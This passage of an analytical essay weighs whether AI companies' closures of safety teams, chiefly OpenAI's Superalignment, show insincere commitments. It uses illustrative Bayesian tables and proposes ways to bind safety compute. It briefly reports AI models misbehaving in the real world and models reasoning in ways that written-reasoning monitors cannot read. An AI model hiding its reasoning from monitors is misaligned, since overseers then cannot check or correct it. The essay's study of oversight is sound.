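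Montgomery gave a commercial and an organisational reason in the same meeting, and both may have been true. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules, and told Bove that it had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics. But a former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how to apply them, and that the team's job had been to show them. Some of the work could therefore be lost even though the rules and most of the people stayed.

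Meta disbanded two teams in a little over a year. Fortune (2022) linked the first closure, of the Responsible Innovation team, to cost-cutting after profits and the share price fell. The following March, the director of a separate Responsible AI team told Bove that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta". Eight months later, Meta split up his team too. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reports that most of its members moved to the group building generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, and that they were supposed to keep supporting responsible AI across the company. This could have been the embedding that OpenAI's leaders later argued for, or Meta may simply have wanted more engineers on its most urgent product.

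Closures were fairly common, so the bare fact that OpenAI closed a team is only weak evidence that its original investment was insincere. It is still some evidence, because Microsoft and Meta may have cared little about this work themselves. Of the three other companies, only Twitter had given a fairly clear sign of sincerity before the closure, and it closed its team only after a new owner took over.

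The companies' circumstances also differed. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people and Twitter about half its staff, and a company in that position may cut work it values. OpenAI more than doubled its staff in the year it closed Superalignment. It was short of chips, but it can't have needed to save the team's 25 salaries.

### Closures and survivors that nobody counts

A closure rate estimated from the news will miss two groups of teams, and the two omissions bias the estimate in opposite directions.

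Some teams shrink or end without public notice. Microsoft's team lost about three-quarters of its people in October 2022, but Platformer didn't describe that cut until the following March, in its report on the closure. For those five months, an outsider would have counted the team as surviving. Companies may also dispute the cuts that are reported. When the Financial Times listed Google among companies that had reduced their responsible AI staff, a Google spokesperson told Bove that the claims were "inaccurate".

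Teams that survive get even less attention. Anthropic's *Research* page lists groups for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and stress-testing of models, but newspapers don't report that these groups still exist.

In a hypothetical industry that has had 40 safety teams, 24 are still running and 16 have closed, eight of them quietly, so the true closure rate is 40%. A newspaper reader who knows of the eight public closures and can name four surviving teams will think that two-thirds of teams close, and will see little significance in the next closure. Someone who finds all 24 survivors on company websites but counts only the eight closures in the news will get a rate of 25%, and the next closure will look more damning than it should.

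### Anthropic's change of plan

A company can also give up a long-term research programme without closing the team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its old goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now puts more effort into research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

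In substance, this resembles what happened at OpenAI after Superalignment, where research shifted from distant systems to current ones. Critics who treat that change as proof of bad faith at OpenAI should be at least a little suspicious of Anthropic too. The main difference between the two cases is what outsiders can check.

Lindsey's first reason is that AI models have started to misbehave in the real world, and somebody has to find out why. The second is that people supervise models largely by reading their written reasoning, which works less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found this with its Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI, a rival, reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's, which supports this part of Anthropic's explanation.

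Google DeepMind had already made a similar decision. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, December 2025) described how the company's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving practical problems and measuring its progress. If two teams at competing companies drop the same research goal within about a year, the research itself is a likely cause. Commercial pressure could also have contributed, since both companies sell AI models and need to control them.

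Stated reasons are weak evidence of commitment, because an uncommitted company could write them too. They are stronger evidence when they are specific enough to be proven false and when the company gives them before anyone has resigned in protest. Anthropic's announcement does well on both points, but it came after the priorities had already shifted over the past year, and outsiders can't learn from its reasons for the change how much compute the old research lost.

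### An update on Superalignment

The same method works for the three explanations of Superalignment's end: OpenAI never meant the pledge, meant it but later abandoned it, or moved the work elsewhere. All three account for the closure, so we need other facts to choose between them.

The probabilities below are illustrative. Teams at other companies often close for ordinary reasons, so the example starts with a 50% probability that the work moved and 25% for each of the other two explanations.

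The first fact is that the promised compute never arrived. The chance of this is 0.9 if OpenAI never meant to provide it and 0.5 if the company lost interest along the way. The chance is 0.2 if OpenAI only moved the work, because it would usually have kept supplying the chips, though it might have planned to supply most of them later. The updated probability of each explanation is its starting probability multiplied by the chance of the fact under that explanation, divided by the sum of the three products so that the results add up to 100%.

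Second, the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. An outsider would expect this if the team's backers lost power that month (probability 0.8). Under the other two explanations, there is no particular reason for the shortage to worsen just then (0.3 each).

| | Never meant | Meant, then abandoned | Work moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance that the compute doesn't arrive | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
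| Product | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Probability after the first fact | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Chance that the shortage then worsens after the crisis | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.150 | 0.222 | 0.067 |
| Probability after both facts | 34% | 51% | 15% |

The missing compute doubles the probability that the pledge was empty, but the timing reverses much of that increase. On these numbers, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI made a sincere commitment and later abandoned it, though this is only slightly more likely than the other two explanations combined.

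Other people would choose other numbers. Salib, for instance, would start with a lower probability that the pledge was empty. He points out that someone who thinks OpenAI was never serious about the risk must also explain away its nonprofit structure and Altman's signature on a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. (This works better as an argument that OpenAI's leaders believed in the danger than as an argument that they meant to hand over the chips. They could have done the first without the second.)

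| Change to the example | Never meant | Meant, then abandoned | Work moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 51% | 15% |
| Start at 50%, 25% and 25% | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Start at 10%, 20% and 70% | 18% | 54% | 28% |
| Missing compute is likelier if the work moved (0.5, not 0.2) | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| A worsening shortage is less telling (0.5, not 0.8) | 42% | 39% | 19% |

The explanation that the work simply moved becomes less likely in every row. The other two are much closer, and which is more likely depends on the starting point and on how much weight the timing deserves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had been there from the beginning, which is a reason to give the timing less weight.

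### Why the two facts overlap

News that the shortage worsened in November also implies that compute was already short, so treating these as separate facts could count the same evidence twice. To avoid this, the chances in the second step have to assume the first fact. They are the chances that the shortage would get worse after the crisis, given that the compute wasn't arriving.

Suppose someone forgets this and instead asks how likely the whole story is, a shortage that then worsened. The probability is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 if the pledge was empty, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 if it was abandoned and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 if the work moved. Used as the only update, these numbers give 34%, 51% and 15%. If the person has already updated on the missing compute, multiplying by them counts it twice and gives 52%, 43% and 5%, which wrongly switches the order of the top two.

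The two facts also come largely from the same people. The half-dozen sources who told Kahn that the compute never came close to the promise include the five who said that access to it got worse. If they were wrong or bitter about one, they may well have been about the other. If there is a 20% chance that this group would have told the same story whatever had happened, the final probabilities are about 29%, 36% and 35%, and the explanation that the work moved is nearly as likely as the leading one. A 20% chance is probably too high, given that OpenAI has had two years to publish a figure that contradicts them, but even a modest doubt about shared sources changes the probabilities a lot.

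### AGI Readiness needs its own update

None of this applies to AGI Readiness. OpenAI hadn't promised that team any compute, and Miles Brundage left to continue his work with fewer constraints, as Fortune put it, not because of a broken pledge.

The useful facts about this team support different explanations. The economists moved as a group to a new chief economist, which might have a probability of 0.8 if OpenAI was only reorganising and 0.4 under either of the other explanations. But Rosie Campbell found no place in the company for the work she had been doing, which might have a probability of 0.4 if OpenAI was only reorganising and 0.8 otherwise. With these guesses, the two facts cancel exactly, leaving outsiders with the probabilities they started with.

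They should probably give "never meant" a lower starting probability than they did for Superalignment. A group of policy advisers with no public budget does much less for a company's reputation than a pledge of a fifth of its chips, so the company has less reason to fake one. Starting at 10%, 30% and 60% seems reasonable, and the known facts do little to change those numbers. So people who cite AGI Readiness as further proof that OpenAI was never sincere are relying almost entirely on what they already thought about Superalignment.

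### Four closures at one company

Lists of OpenAI's dissolved teams usually present the closures as cumulative evidence. Suppose each closure is twice as likely if the company's leaders care little about safety as it is if they care a lot. Starting from even odds, one closure raises the probability that they care little to 67%. Four independent closures would raise it to 94%, because each one doubles the odds, bringing them to 16 to 1.

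But the closures weren't independent. Altman ran the company throughout, apart from a few days in November 2023. Mission Alignment had taken over projects from AGI Readiness, so some of the same work lost its team a second time when OpenAI closed Mission Alignment. The change to Preparedness came within weeks of the July 2026 merger that Stan described, and Constantin links it to the same streamlining that ended OpenAI's video app, Sora.

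If all four closures came from one belief of the leadership, such as that safety researchers belong inside the model-building teams, they count as a single observation and the probability stays at 67%. If Superalignment had its own cause and the other three shared one, they count as two observations and the probability is 80%. The right figure is probably roughly in that range, well below 94%.

Even the count of four is uncertain. Constantin counted three dismantled safety structures, leaving out Mission Alignment, and OpenAI says Preparedness still exists, so accepting both points reduces the count to two.

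The later closures still provide some evidence. OpenAI neither gave AGI Readiness a new leader nor kept and expanded Mission Alignment, and critics would have had to treat either choice as evidence in the company's favour.

### Three conclusions that people run together

When a company dissolves a safety team, critics tend to conclude that the investment was insincere, that it was weak evidence when the company made it, and that the company's next pledge deserves less trust. These conclusions need separate arguments, because each can be true while another is false.

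Whether an investment was insincere depends on what the managers intended at the time. In the example above, the estimated probability that the Superalignment investment was insincere is about a third, with a range from under a fifth to over a half, which is too uncertain for anyone to state insincerity as a fact.

Whether the investment was weak evidence depends on whether an insincere company would have made it too. In the earlier model, all 100 companies announced a team, so outsiders learned nothing from the announcements, even though 50 of them were completely sincere. A committed company can therefore make a sincere pledge and still give outsiders hardly any reason to believe it.

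The July 2023 pledge could have been weak evidence even if Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and every other executive meant it, because its terms were vague and the compute budget was secret from the first day. It would have remained weak evidence if OpenAI had later delivered every chip, although the deliveries themselves would have been excellent evidence if outsiders could have seen them.

When OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, outsiders learned that it could do so within ten months and without asking anyone outside the company. In July 2023 they could only guess how easily OpenAI could back out. A dissolution is often better evidence of how reversible an investment was than of how the managers felt when they made it.

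A company can also give strong evidence of commitment without being committed. If OpenAI had handed over a fifth of its chips to its safety team on the first day, with no way to take them back, that would have been strong evidence, but an unusually rich or reckless company might still have done it for the publicity.

### How far to trust the next pledge

Kahn wrote in May 2024 that the missing compute raised doubts about whether people should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. People have reason to doubt those commitments even if they think the company was sincere.

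Suppose OpenAI makes another pledge like the last one, for a large research budget over several years that it can stop at any time. Suppose also that the probability it keeps the new pledge is 10% if the last one was empty, 40% if it meant the last one and then abandoned it, and 80% if it only moved the work. With the starting probabilities from the example, the overall chance that it keeps the new pledge is about 53%. Updating on the two facts about compute lowers that to 36%.

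If we rule out insincerity and split the probability between the other two explanations in the same proportions as before, the chance starts at 67% and falls to 49%. Trust drops by about as much as it did when insincerity was a possibility, because a company that meant its last promise and then abandoned it may well do so again.

Each additional reversal does further damage, but less than the one before. Suppose a company is either reliable and keeps 80% of its pledges, or unreliable and keeps 30%, and outsiders at first think the two equally likely.

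| Record so far | Chance that the company is reliable | Chance that it keeps the next pledge |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 50% | 55% |
| One broken pledge | 22% | 41% |
| Two broken pledges | 8% | 34% |
| Four broken pledges | 1% | 30% |
| One broken, then one kept | 43% | 52% |

Most of the damage comes from the first two broken pledges. After that, outsiders are nearly certain the company is unreliable, so they learn little from another broken promise. The table also assumes that the reversals are independent, so four that share a cause should count for less than four independent ones.

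OpenAI isn't in the fourth row. It promised a specific amount over a specific period to only one of its four teams, Superalignment. Closing the other three may have been unwise, but the company hadn't said how long they would last.

Keeping one promise restores a good deal of trust, as the bottom row of the table shows. OpenAI kept one in August 2026, when it followed its own rules and paused the work on Astra that lacked the required safeguards. Constantin suggested judging the company by whether it announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers it. A day after Constantin's article appeared, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some of its training.

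That record is relevant mainly to similar promises. Funding four years of research on a problem that no customer has yet is a very different commitment from a two-week pause. The only time OpenAI put a number on a long-term research commitment like that, it apparently fell far short.

It also matters whether the same people are still in charge. After Musk bought Twitter, the previous managers' sincerity was no guide to what promises he would make or keep. Sutskever and Leike have left OpenAI, but Altman and Greg Brockman ran it in 2023 and still do, so its old pledge is still fair evidence about its next one.

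Closing a safety team may also harm other companies. An outsider who has watched OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta close their teams may give little credit to the next company that opens one, even if that company is committed to safety and has never broken a promise. The committed company then gets less in return for its spending, and if it needs a reputation for safety to attract staff or investors, it may choose a smaller team.

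## Ways to make a safety investment harder to undo

A committed company can get more credit for its safety spending by making it harder to stop. In the earlier model, an uncommitted company could profit by closing its team after three quarters, or by keeping the team for four years on a tenth of the promised funding. Most available designs prevent only one of these strategies.

### A fixed share and a schedule

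OpenAI's 2023 pledge was hard to check because it had no schedule and didn't say whose work counted. OpenAI was also inconsistent about what the 20% was a share of. It told the senators in 2024 that it meant the compute it had secured by the time of the pledge. But in a post of 1 August 2024, which NDTV reproduces, Sam Altman promised "at least 20% of the computing resources" with no cut-off date. By Friar's capacity figures, 20% of OpenAI's compute was 0.04 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.38 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

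In a clearer pledge, a company might promise 5% of all the compute it uses, in every quarter for four years, to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In the model, this raises the chance that outsiders catch a company underfunding its team, because an allocation below 5% would clearly break the promise.

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that AI companies commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 on ECI, an index of model capability, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post bases the 25% on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. No leading AI company seems to have made such a pledge.

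The trigger is the weak point because a company would get credit for the pledge now but only have to honor it later, when its chips may be far more valuable and different people may be in charge. A pledge that takes effect in the first quarter is much better evidence of commitment. In either case, the company also has to specify whether the pledge counts monitoring of the kind OpenAI added in 2026.

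### Publishing the share delivered

A clear pledge is of little use if the compute budget stays secret. If a company published each quarter what share of its compute went to safety, the chance of it being caught underfunding safety would rise from the 20% guessed earlier to nearly 100%.

Publication alone isn't enough in the model. A company that funds a tenth of its team for four years gains 60 at the start, spends 16, and loses 40 when outsiders find out, so it still comes out 4 ahead. Publication works if outsiders also grant the reputation quarter by quarter, in proportion to the published funding. An uncommitted company that funds a tenth of its team then spends 1 a quarter for a reputation worth less than 0.4, while a committed company that funds its whole team still gains 5.75.

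Anthropic has come closest to doing this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. The company reported this figure two months later. It covers only one week, and the total leaves out the chips that serve customers. The figure also doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping the share at that level.

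*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce figures that are harder to fake. The company would log every job on its chips, including the hours, chip type, user and model, then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals. Recording the chip type would show whether a safety team was getting the worst hardware, which one Superalignment researcher complained about.

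Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they care most about the share of compute that goes to making models more capable. They think a company could cheat the basic system, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, and the same error applies to safety work, auditors could easily tell a 20% safety share from a 2% one, but couldn't tell a share as small as Anthropic's from zero.

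A company can stop publishing whenever it likes, of course, but anyone can see that a quarterly figure is missing.

### Notice before a closure

A company could promise to announce the closure of any safety team three months ahead, giving its reasons and listing who will take over each task. In the model, this promise makes exposure certain when a company closes its team, and adds three months of funding. An uncommitted company that closes its team after nine months of normal work then spends 40 on the team and loses 40 in reputation, so it ends up losing 20 instead of gaining 10. With the smaller reputation penalty of 28 estimated from OpenAI's staff losses, it would still lose 8.

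OpenAI already has to give advance notice of some corporate changes, but not of closing a safety team. When it restructured its for-profit arm, it signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The nonprofit that controls the company must notify the state at least 21 days before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. It must also give notice before it lets the company move its headquarters out of California, and before any material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports a similar duty covering significant changes in corporate governance.

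A notice requirement doesn't let anyone stop a closure, and rivals can use the three months to recruit the staff. A company can also shrink a team before closing it, as Microsoft did with its ethics and society team. And the Preparedness dispute would just become a dispute over whether the company owed notice. A better rule would avoid the word "dissolve" and require notice whenever a team loses, say, a third of its staff or budget, or has no leader of its own for a month.

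### Decisions that executives can't make alone

Some designs take the decision away from the managers who want the chips. Suppose executives need the board's consent to close the team after three quarters, and must fund it for all four years if the board refuses. If the chance of exposure is 50%, closing the team costs an uncommitted company 50 on average, while four years of funding costs 160. If the board refuses one time in ten, the expected cost is 61, slightly more than the reputation is worth. Requiring the board's consent also protects the team if new managers care less about it.

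OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has authority that executives can't remove alone. Under the memorandum, it belongs to the nonprofit's board, has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that nobody had resisted.

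The memorandum also requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. OpenAI can't cancel the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. That is stronger protection than Superalignment's backers had in 2023, when their influence depended on a board whose members could lose their seats within days.

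But the nonprofit's board is largely the company's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from autumn 2026, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that September. In most disputes over resources, the same nine people would therefore be on both sides. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to ask for such staff, but doesn't clearly require it to. It also doesn't protect the budget of any particular research team.

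### What the law requires

No rule that applies to OpenAI appears to require it to keep a safety team or a fixed amount of safety compute. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code that OpenAI signed, comes closest by requiring companies to provide appropriate resources. The amount should presumably grow as the risks do, but the code sets no minimum, so a company could halve a team's compute and argue that the remainder was still appropriate. The requirement probably doesn't cover research on systems that don't exist yet.

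The code is more specific about reporting lines. It presumes that a company has divided responsibility properly if, among other things, at least one senior executive supports and monitors risk management without also running research or product development. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams doesn't match that description very well, but the company may have given the role to someone else, and the code allows other arrangements.

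Signatories must also describe in their safety frameworks who is responsible for managing risk. They must explain every change in a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. If a framework names a team, the office should learn quickly if that team is closed. But the code is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission could enforce only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

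American state law requires less. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets no minimum for safety staff or budget. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's law requires frameworks identical to California's.

### Money that has left the company

A company can't take back money it has already given to outside researchers, so outsiders don't need to watch what it does next. In the model, a gift of more than 60 on the first day would be enough to show that the company is committed.

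OpenAI gave some money to outside researchers. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could receive $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could receive $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs.

Closing Superalignment didn't let OpenAI recover grants it had already paid, though any instalments it still owed were easier to stop. But the programme was small enough that a company that wanted only a good reputation could easily have afforded it. Its $10 million was less than 1% of the roughly $1.6 billion that a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 chips was worth over four years, and Schmidt paid part of the $10 million.

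OpenAI has funded outside safety research since then. In February 2026 it committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. Once the fund has the money, OpenAI can't move it to a product. But $7.5 million is about 100 minutes of revenue at the rate OpenAI had reached by that August. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes a six-month programme that began in September and offers stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. The company could withdraw that access at any time.

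Larger gifts to outside safety researchers would be better evidence of a company's commitment, but money doesn't give those researchers everything they need. They usually can't study the company's unreleased models, and those who hope for another grant have a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

### The case for staying flexible

Good managers also have reasons to avoid binding themselves, because research plans fail. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. If either had promised four more years of that work, its researchers would now be doing something they no longer thought was the best use of their time. A guaranteed budget can also protect a team whose methods are out of date, because its leader never has to persuade a sceptic that the work is still worth funding.

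The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a company making an irreversible investment gives up the option to wait for more information, and that the value of this option is part of the investment's cost.

Suppose a company has a fixed safety budget for four years and can spend it on one of two research approaches. The ambitious approach has an even chance of producing work worth 20 a year or nothing, and the company will find out which after one year. The modest approach reliably produces work worth 8 a year.

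| How the company can spend the budget | Year 1 | Years 2–4 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest approach for all four years | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Ambitious approach for all four years | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Ambitious approach, switching to the modest one if it fails | 10 | 42 | 52 |

The freedom to redirect the budget after a year is worth 12, 30% more than the better of the two locks. A sincere company might reasonably refuse to give up that freedom just to impress outsiders.

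But the gain depends on where the money goes. If the managers move the budget to a product whenever the ambitious approach fails, the expected value of the safety work is 10 + 30 = 40, no better than the lock. If they move it after a year even when the research succeeds, the value is only 10. The company needs to be able to change its research, but outsiders have reason to worry that it can also stop doing safety research.

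### Binding the total and not the team

A company can give up one of these freedoms and keep the other. It could promise a share of its compute to safety research for four years, while staying free to close teams, move people and drop methods that don't work. In the example, that promise still allows the full 52.

There is some evidence that a lab can make a promise like this without giving up much. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among safety research, capability research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested that hold these shares constant, committing before anyone knows how the safety technology will turn out sacrifices little, unless safety work also advances capability. Quite a lot of real safety work does, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

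The company could still break this promise, so it would also need to make the promise binding. For example, it could sign a contract to pay an independent research fund the value of any compute it fails to deliver. In the model, closing or underfunding the team would then save nothing, so an uncommitted company wouldn't sign. A committed company that ran out of good projects would lose control of some money, but the money would still pay for safety research.

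To check whether a company has given safety research the share of compute it promised, an outsider would need to see the company's total compute for each quarter, a definition of safety research written in advance, and an audited figure for the share delivered. The definition matters most, because without it the company could meet its quota by relabelling product work as safety research. Someone outside the company should have to approve any change to the definition.

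AI companies are starting to let outside auditors work inside them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first outside assessors, with rules for talking to employees, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. They assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, but not its compute budget. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures such as the compute shares it published in September.

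Even a perfect audit of compute can't show whether the research is worth doing. A company could deliver every promised chip and use them all on safe, dull experiments. The researchers would know, so they also need to be able to tell outsiders without losing their jobs or their shares.
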